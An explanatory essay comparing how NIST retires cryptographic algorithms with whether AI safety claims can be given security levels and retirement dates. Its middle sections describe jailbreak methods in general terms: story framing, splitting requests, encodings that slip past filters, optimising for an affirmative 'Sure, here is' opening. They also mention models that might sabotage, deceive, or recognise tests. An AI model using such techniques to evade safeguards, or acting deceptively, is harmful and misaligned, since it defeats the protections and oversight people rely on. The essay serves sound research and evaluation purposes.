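# Why AI safety claims cannot be retired the way cryptographic algorithms are

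## What each kind of claim says, and how a cryptographic algorithm is retired

A cryptographic algorithm is a published mathematical procedure for keeping data secret, or for proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Banks, browsers, phones and governments depend on a fairly small number of these algorithms, and none lasts forever, because computers get faster and mathematicians find better attacks. Standards bodies therefore set a minimum strength, compare each algorithm with it, and announce years ahead when users must stop using those that fall short. Usually a stronger algorithm is ready by then.

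Developers of artificial intelligence also make safety claims that can go out of date. A company releasing a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to answer questions and carry out tasks) may state that the model will not give useful help to someone building a biological weapon, or that it is very unlikely to sabotage the company's own work. Such a statement can become wrong within months if people find ways around the protections or the company changes the model. Researchers differ on whether these claims could also have a service life, with a set level, an end date and a successor. Some think the procedure does not fit AI, while others are trying to give AI systems a measurable security level. Still others think the comparison makes cryptography seem more orderly than its record shows. Judging between these views requires writing out both kinds of claim in full.

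### The form of a cryptographic claim

Consider a digital signature. A bank signs its payment orders with a private key that it alone holds, and anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. "This signature scheme is secure" is too vague to test, so cryptographers describe a game between an attacker and a referee:

1. The referee generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
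2. The attacker chooses messages, one at a time, and the referee returns a valid signature on each. The attacker may ask at most *q* times.
3. The attacker may spend at most *t* basic operations of computing, spread over the game as it likes.
4. The attacker hands in one message with one signature, and wins if the signature passes the check and the referee never signed that message.

The claim is then one sentence with three numbers in it: no attacker limited to *t* operations and *q* queries wins this game with probability greater than *ε*. In symbols, for every attacker *A* within those limits,

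Pr[*A* wins] ≤ *ε*.

The rules of the game make up the threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Here the assumptions are deliberately generous to the attacker. The attacker can get messages of their choosing signed, and a forged signature on gibberish counts as a win, although few real forgers could get a bank to sign messages they chose and most would gain nothing from signed gibberish. A scheme that is secure under these rules is also secure against attackers who can do less or who need to forge a particular message. The winning condition is unambiguous because a computer runs the signature check and returns yes or no. Anyone who finds a method that wins more often than *ε* within the limits has refuted the claim, and other people can rerun the method to confirm the result.

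Secrecy uses a different game, in which the attacker submits two messages of equal length, the referee tosses a coin to choose which one to encrypt, and the attacker guesses which it was. Random guessing wins half the time, so *ε* here limits how far the attacker's probability of winning can exceed one half.

A claim of this form is narrow and does not cover a thief who copies the key or an employee who signs whatever arrives by email. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly states that its strength figures hold only if the user generated the key correctly.

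No one has proved such a bound outright for the algorithms in everyday use either. Cryptographers can often prove a conditional result, that anyone who could win the game could also solve some mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number, on which decades of public effort have made only limited progress. The numbers in the claim come from the best attack that effort has produced, meaning the published method that breaks the system with the fewest resources.

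### Security level in bits

An algorithm has *n* bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2ⁿ basic operations. The easiest case is a good cipher with a 128-bit key, where nobody knows a method much better than trying keys one after another. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who can afford 2⁸⁰ guesses finds the right key with probability

2⁸⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸,

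or about one chance in 281 trillion.

A budget of 2⁸⁰ guesses is large but realistic. A million machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would get through it in two weeks, but they would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. A single number can stand in for both *t* and *ε* because an attacker with half the budget has half the chance of success, so the budget divided by the chance is 2¹²⁸ whatever the budget is.

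Because the scale is logarithmic, a small change in bits is a large change in work. Going from 112 bits to 128 multiplies the attacker's work by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The million machines above would take about 165 million years to break a 112-bit key, but the margin is there to allow for better methods as well as better machines. If a mathematician found a shortcut that saved a factor of 2³⁰, the 112-bit algorithm would become an 82-bit algorithm, and the same machines would break it in eight weeks. The 128-bit algorithm would drop to 98 bits, which would still take them about 10,000 years to break.

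A key can be much longer than its security level in bits. RSA, a widely used algorithm for signatures and for exchanging keys, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number called the modulus. Because there are much faster ways to factor than trying every divisor, Barker and Roginsky's draft rates a 2,048-bit RSA modulus at only 112 bits of security and a 3,072-bit modulus at 128. Elliptic-curve signatures rely on a different mathematical problem, and their security level is half their key length, so a 256-bit curve provides 128 bits. Since bits of security measure different algorithms on one scale, a standards body can set a single minimum for all of them.

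### Four steps of retirement

NIST writes the cryptographic rules for US federal agencies, and much of industry follows them voluntarily. NIST's procedure for retiring an algorithm amounts to a four-step loop.

Retiring a cryptographic algorithm begins with a required level of security, which for federal agencies is at least 112 bits when they encrypt or sign data. The next step is to compare the best known attack with that level. NIST's guide to key management includes a table of estimated strengths by algorithm and key length. The latest draft of that guide, *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), removes the dates on which algorithms lose approval and refers readers to the separate transition document. Because the strength estimates and the decisions based on them are in different documents, NIST can revise one without reopening the other.

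The third step is a status with a date. Barker and Roginsky define four statuses:

- **Acceptable**: agencies may use the algorithm and key length in line with the guidance.
- **Deprecated**: agencies may still use it, but there is some security risk, and the owner of the data has to decide whether to accept that risk.
- **Disallowed**: agencies may no longer use it for the stated purpose.
- **Legacy use**: agencies may use it only on data that somebody protected earlier, for example to decrypt an old file or check an old signature.

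Deprecation is the announced, staged withdrawal of an algorithm, which is first allowed but discouraged and then disallowed from a set date. While the algorithm is "deprecated", users decide whether to keep using it. Legacy use covers data that the old algorithm has already protected. Barker and Roginsky say that software should, by default, treat such data as having no more assurance than unprotected data.

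An algorithm's status is a policy decision, and an agency can decide against an algorithm that nobody has broken. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to search their systems for algorithms that were not on its recommended lists. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, a security developer's commentary, pointed out that the NSA typically recommends one algorithm in each broad family. The absence of a popular elliptic curve from the list therefore did not mean that the NSA had judged it insecure.

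The last step is to name a replacement. Triple DES, an old cipher, has been through the whole process. Under the 2024 draft, agencies may no longer encrypt with it and may decrypt with it only as legacy use. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), is acceptable at all three of its key lengths. The process then repeats, with AES as the algorithm being monitored.

### From 112 to 128 bits, and away from quantum-vulnerable algorithms

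Two retirements are now under way. The first is of the kind just described, and for several years NIST had planned to raise the minimum from 112 bits to 128 on 1 January 2031. The second is a response to quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer factor big numbers and solve the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on. This would break RSA, elliptic-curve signatures and the common methods by which two parties agree on a secret key. Longer keys would not help much, so these systems need to be replaced with post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms built on other mathematics.

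In their 2024 draft, Barker and Roginsky changed the first plan to accommodate the second. Ciphers and hash functions (which condense a message into a short fingerprint) would still move to 128 bits at the start of 2031. For signatures and key exchange, the draft dropped the compulsory move to 128 bits and only deprecated the 112-bit versions after 2030, so that agencies would not have to migrate twice within a few years, first to longer RSA keys and then away from RSA. Barker and Roginsky justified the delay on the grounds that 112 bits did not appear to be in imminent danger. If attacks on 112-bit signatures and key exchange become viable, the move to 128 bits becomes compulsory.

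As of December 2026 the quantum timetable is final. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) proposed the dates in a first draft, and a NIST slide deck, Regenscheid's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), still listed 2030 and 2035 as proposed in March 2026. NIST published the final report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on 27 October. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the report keeps both dates. The vulnerable algorithms become deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035, with the five years between meant for lower-risk systems and older technology. The document on moving from 112 to 128 bits is less settled. Barker and Roginsky's revision was still a draft in April 2026, and the last final edition then in force was Barker and Roginsky (2019), under the same title.

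| Algorithms | To end of 2030 | 2031 to 2035 | After 2035 | Where the rule stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and elliptic-curve signatures and key exchange, 112 bits or more | Acceptable | Deprecated | Disallowed | Final, October 2026 |
| SHA-1 and the 224-bit hash functions, for new protection | Deprecated | Disallowed | Disallowed | Draft, October 2024 |
| AES with keys of 128 bits or more | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | No retirement planned |

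The first row does not show a change that matters for the comparison with AI. The 2024 draft from Barker and Roginsky deprecated RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 only where they gave less than 128 bits of security. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that the final quantum report deprecates them at all approved key sizes. A 3,072-bit RSA key meets the new 128-bit minimum against every attack an ordinary computer can run, but it is still deprecated because of a forecast about quantum computers.

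The attack has been worked out on paper, but nobody has publicly reported a machine that can run it. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a June memorandum from the US government's budget office, described a code-breaking quantum computer as "not yet known to exist" but possible within the coming decade. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, reported that some technology companies, including Microsoft, have warned that one could arrive within five years. In late October, EconoTimes reported that nobody had built one. In early December, the NSA pressed the operators of national security systems to start replacing vulnerable algorithms, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 for new acquisitions. EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026) described the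 danger as coming from future machines. Garrett noted that readers had taken the NSA's statement to mean anything from "all cryptography is broken" to "everything is fine". On 3 December, NIST (2026) issued a statement on what recent research implies for cryptographic security. Any claim that no working attack exists therefore needs a date, because it could stop being true.

One reason to act on a forecast is that an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and store it until there is a quantum computer that can break the encryption, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". If a hospital sends a medical file in 2028 that must stay private for fifteen years, the file is already exposed if the machine arrives by 2043. Replacing the algorithm in 2040 would not protect that file. Signatures are less urgent in this respect, because a forger needs the machine at the moment of forging. Federal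 deadlines follow the same order. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a White House executive order of 22 June, requires agencies to move their most valuable and sensitive systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The 2035 target for federal systems as a whole comes from an earlier presidential memorandum (gHale, *Roadmap to Quantum Transition*, 2026).

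In August 2024 NIST published standards for three replacements, the key-exchange method ML-KEM and the signature methods ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Vought's memorandum describes SLH-DSA as a fallback, because it relies on hash functions, whereas ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), so a discovery that damaged one would not necessarily affect the other. SLH-DSA has much larger signatures, however, and signing is slower. Vought says only that the new algorithms are "believed to be sufficiently secure", after a ten-year public process in which cryptographers tried to break the candidates. AES needs no replacement, since quantum computers weaken ciphers of its kind much less.

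### Misuse claims and misalignment claims

An AI safety claim is a statement that an AI system, used in a specified way, will not cause or enable a specified harm beyond a specified degree. Developers vary widely in how carefully they specify the system, the use, the harm and the degree. The claims can also be grouped by where the harm would start.

A misuse claim is about people trying to get harmful help from a model. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a report on new protections for its model Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model could significantly help a person with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. But it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. It claimed that the protections made the model robust against persistent attempts to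 misuse it for such weapons. They were mainly meant to block long, step-by-step help that would add to what a person could do without the model, and Anthropic did not promise to block every isolated fact.

The protections in that report are safeguards, measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. One common safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Another is a filter, often a second AI model, that checks users' messages and the main model's replies and blocks dangerous exchanges.

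A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. The user might wrap the request in a story, split it into innocent-looking pieces, or write it in a code that the model can read but the filter cannot. Many jailbreaks work once, on one question. A universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a field. Developers worry about it far more, because a person planning a weapon needs answers to many questions. Studies use different thresholds for "most".

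Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means having people or programs try to break the system. They often report the result as an attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. The two rates can differ widely. If a tester tries ten phrasings of each of 100 forbidden questions and exactly one phrasing works for each question, the rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by requests.

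A misalignment claim is about harmful things the model might do of its own accord. Anthropic published an example in October 2025, in a pilot report on sabotage risk from the models it had in use that summer. The company concluded that there was a very low but not entirely negligible risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument drew on tests of the models' behaviour, limits to what the models could do without anyone noticing, and the company's monitoring of how its own staff used them.

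Testing differs between the two kinds of claim. For a misuse claim, the tester plays the attacker, much as in the signature game, and can see a success directly in the model's output. A misalignment claim involves no outside attacker, so the tester has to build a situation in which a badly disposed model would have both a reason and a chance to do harm, and then watch what it does. If the model does no harm, it may be well disposed, but it may also have recognised the situation as a test or lacked the skill at the time to do the harm.

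Some developers combine these different sorts of evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and railways, where an operator has to persuade a regulator before starting up. The developer states the main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and continues until each of the smallest claims rests on a test result, a measurement or an openly stated assumption. A safety case for the weapons claim above might break it into "the filters block nearly all requests of this kind", "finding a universal jailbreak takes more skill and time than such a person has" and "the company would notice and repair a jailbreak before anyone finished using it". If one of these fails, a reader can see how much of the argument depended on it.

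People who doubt that AI safety claims can be retired like algorithms point to differences of scope, unit and replacement. The signature claim covers one game, and a computer can check who has won. "Significant help towards a weapon" covers an open-ended range of conversations, and an expert has to judge whether the help was significant. Attacks on ciphers are measured in basic operations, so 112-bit and 128-bit security differ by a fixed factor. Jailbreak testers count hours of work, attempts, money or success rates, and have no agreed way to convert between them. When NIST disallows RSA, it can name ML-KEM and ML-DSA as replacements, but a developer who withdraws a claim about a model may have no other model for which the same claim is better supported.

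## The view that the retirement model does not fit AI

The case against giving AI safety claims a service life draws mainly on three computer-security specialists. David Evans is a professor at the University of Virginia. Nicholas Carlini, who worked at Google and later at Anthropic, has spent about a decade breaking machine-learning systems. Bruce Schneier wrote *Applied Cryptography*, a bestselling handbook of the 1990s. They were comparing how well defences hold up in different fields and did not discuss retirement dates. Applying their comparisons to retirement requires the further premise that a withdrawal timetable only works for a defence that starts strong and weakens slowly enough for people to act.

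### Three fields on one scale

Near the end of his May 2018 keynote, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, David Evans showed a table headed "Security State-of-the-Art" comparing cryptography, system security (protecting ordinary software and machines from intruders) and adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on learned models). For each field, the table gave the probability that an attack succeeds, the usual threat models and the status of proofs. Cryptographers limit an attacker's information or resources in their threat models, and they require proofs. In system security, threat models cover an attacker's capabilities and motives, and proofs are common. For machine learning, the only threat models Evans listed were "white-box" attacks, where the attacker can see inside the model, and "black-box" attacks, where the attacker can only send it inputs. Under proofs,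 he wrote "making progress?".

By that December the question mark had become an exclamation mark. But Evans's *Can Machine Learning Ever Be Trustworthy?* also listed "huge gaps to close": threat models were unrealistic, verification worked only on tiny models, and attackers often broke experimental defences quickly.

Carlini reused the column of probabilities and added the level at which specialists would call a defence broken. The resulting figures appear, with credit to Evans, in Carlini's 2019 slides, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, and again in a 2021 talk.

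| Field | Attack's chance of success against a good defence | Chance at which the defence counts as broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| System security | 2⁻³² (1 in 4.3 billion) | 2⁻²⁰ (about 1 in a million) |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ (1 in 2) | 2⁰ (always) |

The cryptography figure is the chance of guessing a 128-bit key in one try. A method that doubled this chance would still be useless to a thief, but cryptographers would call the cipher broken and start thinking about a successor. In system security, many protections hide a random number in a program's memory, and an intruder has to guess it to take control. The system security figures are rough. In *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini*, a January 2025 episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Carlini said such protections provide about 20 bits of security, and five once broken.

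The machine-learning row comes from image classifiers, programs that name what is in a picture. An adversarial example is a picture altered, often invisibly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The best defended classifiers correctly identify roughly half of such pictures, and against a broken defence the attack works every time. On the podcast, Carlini called this one bit of security, which a successful attack paper cuts to zero. Some classifiers do a little better than half, but in another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said that 70% accuracy under attack only means an attacker should try about four times. If each try has a 30% chance of success, the probability that at least one of four works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

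For retirement, the gap between the two columns matters more than the size of the first. A cipher that drops from 128 bits to 127 has failed by its designers' standard, but Carlini estimates that an attack has to come down to about 2⁸⁰ operations before a nation could probably carry it out. If attacks improve in steps, that 47-bit gap gives a standards body time to publish a warning, set a date and wait for users to move. In the machine-learning row, a single bit separates the best defence available from none, so there is no interval in which a defence could usefully be marked "deprecated" while users move off it.

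### Cryptography before Shannon

In both slide decks, Carlini asked whether machine-learning security was where cryptography had been in the 1990s, and answered "maybe not". His first reason was the table. He placed the field at a much earlier stage, "crypto pre-Shannon".

Claude Shannon was the American mathematician who, in 1949, published a definition of secrecy. A cipher is perfectly secret if seeing the encrypted message *c* tells an eavesdropper nothing new about the original message. For every possible message *m*,

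Pr[*m* given *c*] = Pr[*m*].

Once Shannon had defined perfect secrecy, he could prove that it requires a random key at least as long as the message. Before that, people judged a cipher largely by whether anyone had broken it.

In a summer-school class, *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Evans (2019) described the threat models and security goal that cryptographers had developed. They distinguish three kinds of attacker: one who can only intercept messages, one who can have chosen messages encrypted, and one who can have chosen ciphertexts decrypted. Their goal, semantic security, is exact: an attacker who holds the encrypted message has no advantage over one who does not. Evans asked whether machine learning could develop equally precise threat models and matching proofs, and used Carlini's term for the state of the field at the time, "Pre-Shannon".

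Researchers on image classifiers defined an attack as an altered picture that lies within a fixed numerical distance of the original and changes the classifier's answer. Evans thought this was probably the wrong definition. Evans objected that every classifier has such examples, that the distance limit is an unnatural restriction on an attacker, and that the definition gives all successes the same value. Someone who hides malicious code in a PDF needs the code to run and the file to get past the detector, but does not need the new file to resemble the old one. When Evans's group searched for evasive files on that basis, one simple insertion worked on 162 of 500 malicious PDFs.

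Schneier's comparison with cryptography is more hopeful. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, he agreed that machine learning is nowhere near as mathematically sound as cryptography, and described it as "hack after hack, kludge after kludge". But the field reminded him of codebreaking in the 1990s, when attacks came easily and new defences soon fell, and he expected the science to settle as it had then. His comparison is partly about something different from Carlini's. Schneier was describing the pace of attack and repair, whereas Carlini complained that nobody had defined what they were defending. Cryptographers in the 1990s broke many ciphers, but they could generally agree on when a cipher was broken. Image-classifier researchers can also agree on when a defence is broken, if they accept an arbitrary limit on how much an attacker may change an image. Carlini's complaint is stronger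 for language models, and he raised it with an audience of people who work on them.

### Nine thousand papers, then a harder problem

Carlini gave the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* in about 2024 to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. He offered it as a cautionary tale. A model that refuses when someone asks how to end all humans looks aligned, but there are countless other ways to phrase the question, and some of them get past the refusal. People want models to behave well in the worst case, which researchers working on image classifiers had been trying to achieve for ten years.

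That field began with the discovery that small changes to an image could make a classifier give any wrong answer. In Carlini's example, a classifier correctly identified a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then identified an almost identical picture as guacamole with 99% confidence. Nobody stands to gain from this particular error, but it pointed to a weakness in machine-learning models generally, and researchers wrote more than nine thousand papers on it.

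Researchers checking a classifier's defences had an unusual advantage, because the work is almost mechanical. Developers train a classifier by gradient descent. They compute the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are, work out how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the loss, and adjust the parameters to reduce it. An attacker does the same calculation but keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image's pixels to increase the loss. Attackers can use this method against any classifier trained by gradient descent. Ordinary software has no comparable method, so people have to hunt for its flaws one at a time.

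Most defences failed anyway. Carlini and colleagues broke seven of the nine they examined from one 2018 conference. *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* reports that they later broke all thirteen they took from the leading conferences of 2018 to 2020, mostly with attacks already in the literature, and reduced accuracy under attack to roughly zero. Carlini also described to the alignment researchers a more recent defence from a top security conference, whose classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures. When Carlini ran the published attack, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient one way helped the classifier, following it the other way should hurt it. Reversing the direction took a one-character change to the code and brought accuracy down to 5%.

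Carlini also showed the field's best results, since bad papers are easy to find in any field. The record accuracy under attack had been rising in roughly a straight line when other researchers introduced a standard test called AutoAttack in 2020. If that trend had continued, the record would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk. Instead, it levelled off and improved little in four years. Carlini conceded that researchers may have chosen too hard a problem, since they assumed an attacker who could see the whole model and change any pixel.

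Adversarial training and certified defences did hold up. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks during training and teach the classifier the right answers to them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. In a December 2018 talk, Evans reported one such check on a small model that reads handwritten digits. For 970 of 1,000 test images, a solver established that no change within the limit could fool the system undetected. This claim is nearly as exact as a cryptographic one, but it covers only small changes to those 970 images.

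Carlini told the alignment researchers that their problem was worse. An image classifier simply has to give an altered picture its original label. A language model might be required never to explain how to build a bomb, and Carlini asked what mathematical function equals 1 whenever a model gives such instructions and 0 otherwise. No one has written down such a function, and an automated attack needs more than that, because it has to measure whether one failed attempt came closer than another. Researchers get around this by searching for inputs that make the model begin its reply with words like "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". This sometimes works, but if the search fails, some other wording may still get the answer. Ordinary gradient descent also does not carry over to text, because text is made of separate words, which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts as they can a pixel.

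Carlini agreed that text might be easier to defend than images, because there are far fewer possible inputs. But while Carlini could say within two days whether a new image defence worked, for a language-model defence, "I don't think anyone in the world knows how to do this". Testing therefore consists of people doing their best for a while. Ege Cakar, a Harvard student who wrote up a later guest lecture, records Carlini's complaint that security evaluations in machine learning are "ill-defined". A cryptography paper would be rejected without review if its evidence for a scheme was that several people on Twitter had failed to break it in a few hours.

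NIST can compare the best known attack on a cipher with a required security level because other people can check how much work a new attack takes. If nobody can tell promptly whether an AI safeguard works, nobody can say with confidence that it has dropped below a threshold, and a withdrawal date would depend on which testers happened to examine it.

Carlini extended the argument to harmful things a model might do unprompted. If a determined attacker cannot make a model deceive its user, the model is unlikely to do so by chance, so resistance to attack gives an estimate of the worst case. That would usefully link misuse claims to misalignment claims. The argument is less helpful if the model has an aim of its own, since it would then choose when to deceive. It also depends on first showing that no attacker can succeed, and Carlini says nobody knows how to do that.

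### The price of one more bit

Cryptographers can also stay ahead of attackers with little extra computation. Schneier wrote in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* in June 2026 that adding one bit to a key gives the defender slightly more work and doubles the attacker's. AES, for example, scrambles each block of data in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key and 10 with a 128-bit key. The longer key therefore gives the user about 40% more work, but it multiplies the number of possible keys by 2¹²⁸.

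A standards body that sees attacks improving can therefore ask for longer keys well before anyone is in danger, and most users will hardly notice the difference. RSA against quantum computers is the exception. Developers of AI safeguards have no known setting that, like key length, doubles an attacker's work for a few per cent of extra effort. In Cakar's account of the Harvard lecture, Carlini said that a larger filter model is more robust but costs more to run on every query, so engineers have to compromise. Making a filter stricter turns away more people with legitimate questions.

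Schneier was contrasting cryptography with computer security in general, where he sees a fast arms race in which the advantage can shift from defender to attacker overnight. He did not mention safety claims, but extending his point to them seems fair for misuse claims, where attackers and developers do respond to each other. A misalignment claim involves no outside attacker whose work a developer could double.

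### Weak points in the argument

The table's figures for ciphers and classifiers are not fully comparable. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini explained "broken at 2¹²⁷" as the number of steps needed to recover a key, whereas the slides give 2⁻¹²⁷ as a probability. The two measures are interchangeable for a cipher but not for a classifier, where the one-half is the share of pictures on which a complete attack succeeds, and each attack may take thousands of steps.

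Figures in Evans's 2018 keynote show how much this matters. Against an undefended classifier of handwritten digits, an attacker who could only submit images and read the scores needed an average of about 118,000 queries per success, a little under 2¹⁷. An attacker with access to the model's parameters needed about 566 steps, or about 2⁹. By the table's measure, a classifier that can be fooled this reliably has roughly zero bits of security. Measured by the attacker's effort, it has about nine or seventeen bits, depending on the threat model and on whether one counts steps or queries. The fields would still rank in the same order, since 118,000 queries require trivial computing compared with 2⁸⁰ operations, but the table cannot support the precise contrast of 128 bits with one.

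The machine-learning row also describes image classifiers, and Carlini has said that language models look more tractable, though still very hard. People attacking a company's hosted model usually cannot see its gradients, whereas the old image problem was set up in the attacker's favour. The table is also old. Evans drew it up in 2018, and Carlini had extended it by 2019 and was still repeating its image-classifier figures in January 2025. By 2026 some language-model safeguards were withstanding large automated tests. Carlini had said in early 2025 that better reasoning in models might bring robustness within a couple of years, though he was not optimistic about it.

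Nicolas Papernot, who also works on machine-learning security, drew the opposite lesson from the comparison with cryptography. In remarks reported by the National Academies, Papernot argued that machine learning, like cryptography, can largely be expressed mathematically and so should allow a principled approach to security. This is true of the models, since a language model is a function from numbers to numbers, and Carlini has used that fact to extract part of a commercial model's parameters. But harm has no formula, so Papernot's hope looks better founded for claims such as "no change below this size alters the answer" than for claims about whether a model will help with weapons.

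A retirement procedure does not need a proof of security either. Carlini pointed out that AES has none. Cryptographers can show that particular known attacks will not work on it, and beyond that they rely on the best people having tried and failed to break it for some 25 years. Carlini thought AI safeguards might conceivably improve through the same long cycle of attack and repair, although a cipher only has to be hard to break and a model also has to be useful. But AES has an exact definition of a break, recovering the key in fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps, and cryptographers can test any proposed attack against that definition. After 25 years of attack and repair on a language model's safeguards, people could still disagree about whether a particular answer was a break.

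## The view that AI systems can be given a security level

Other researchers see the same record as a sign that the field is young. Cryptographers took decades to agree on definitions, units and key lengths, and these researchers think AI security is partway through the same process. They hope developers will be able to state how much effort it takes to break a system, and strengthen it when that figure gets too low, though none of them promises an unbreakable model.

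### Making an attack cost more than it is worth

A Microsoft team attacks the company's AI products before criminals do, and it had covered more than 100 of them by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the goal of practical security as raising the cost of a successful attack, ideally well beyond what the attacker would gain. They think this is the only goal available to developers of language models. Earlier theoretical work had shown that if a model has any chance of producing some output, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it. Refusal training can therefore make a harmful answer harder to get, but not impossible.

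Developers can make attacks harder through repeated rounds of attack and repair, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 models, and governments can deter attackers by punishing them. In January 2025 Bullwinkel and colleagues judged that most models were still easy to jailbreak, and that this was why real attackers rarely used more demanding methods. They expected security to improve, as it had against buffer overflows, programming errors that let an intruder take over a machine by sending a program more data than it has room for. Buffer overflows were a serious problem in the early 2000s and still occur, but layers of defence now contain most of them.

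FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, put the same view more bluntly in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026): "Every frontier AI model has a price to break." In July 2026, it ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models, counting a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest. The estimated cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. Every weakness belonged to a known class of attack that some developer already defended against, so FAR.AI concluded that closing the gap required no scientific breakthrough.

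That is good evidence that careless developers could catch up with careful ones. It is weaker evidence about how far careful developers can go, since FAR.AI tested a selection of attacks and expects skilled attackers to find more. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, also credited recent progress to effort and investment rather than to models getting smarter, but added that the testers had jailbroken every model they tried.

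The economic argument is harder to apply to AI than to ciphers. At 128 bits, an attack costs more than anyone can pay, so a standards body does not need to know what the secret is worth. If an attack costs less, the value of the target matters. A developer can estimate what a fraudster stands to earn, but not what a weapon is worth to a terrorist, and would have to estimate the terrorist's budget and skill instead. Attackers can also share the cost of a jailbreak. Guessing one bank customer's AES key does not help anyone guess the next customer's, whereas a universal jailbreak posted on a forum is nearly free for its second user. FAR.AI found that some working jailbreaks used pieces that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. The cost of finding a jailbreak would therefore have to exceed its combined value to everyone who might use it before the developer fixes it. The argument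 does not apply directly to misalignment claims, which involve no outside attacker.

### A security game for AI

Every system can be broken with enough resources, but that doesn't settle what counts as breaking it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a definition in the style of the signature game. It focuses mainly on agents, programs that use a language model to take actions such as reading email or calling other software.

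They describe an AI system as two procedures. The first turns training data into a model. The second uses the model to produce a result from the user's prompt and a context, which may include the developer's instructions and any documents the system has fetched. A single function, φ, represents everything the designers want from the system. It equals 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless for that prompt and context, and 0 otherwise.

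Even without an attacker the system will sometimes fail, so Villa and colleagues first define how well it works in ordinary use. A system is *p*-complete if φ equals 1 with probability at least *p* when the prompt and context come from someone who has not seen the model and is not interfering with it. The security game then runs as follows:

1. The referee collects data and trains the model in several rounds. An attacker with the power to tamper may replace the data in some of them.
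2. Depending on the threat model, the referee may show the attacker the finished model or let the attacker put questions to it.
3. The attacker chooses a prompt and, if the threat model permits, a context.
4. The system produces a result, and the attacker wins if φ equals 0. A separate rule cancels trivial wins. An attacker who trained the model to believe that elephants fly, for example, does not win by asking it whether they do.

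The attacker's advantage is the increase in failures over the ordinary rate:

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − *p*).

If a system fails 1% of the time in ordinary use and 5% of the time against an attacker, the attacker's advantage is 4 percentage points. A system is secure to level ε if no efficient attacker has an advantage greater than ε.

Villa and colleagues prove two main results within this framework. The first concerns a system in which one AI proposes an output and another accepts or rejects it. If the proposer reliably meets one requirement, such as usefulness, and the checker reliably enforces another, such as harmlessness, the combination meets both. An attacker's chance of breaking the whole system is at most the sum of the chances of breaking each part, so parts that fail 2% and 3% of the time make a system that fails at most 5% of the time. Designers could then analyse the parts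 separately, as cryptographers do, but they would still need to know each part's failure rate. The theorem also does not show that adding a second filter behind the first multiplies the attacker's work.

Their second result is a conflict between secrecy and usefulness. Suppose an attacker knows all but one item of the training data, sees the finished model, and still cannot tell which of two candidates was the missing item, except with a small advantage ε. Villa and colleagues show that a program trained this way on *n* pictures to tell cats from dogs is right with probability at most

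1/2 + *n*ε.

The proof swaps the labels on the training pictures one at a time. Each swap can change the program's behaviour only slightly, or the attacker would notice, yet after *n* swaps the program should call every cat a dog. With 10,000 pictures and an ε of one in a million, the program can be right at most 51% of the time. With an ε of one in 10,000, the limit is above 100% and so has no effect. The conflict therefore arises only if developers demand something close to cryptographic secrecy for every item.

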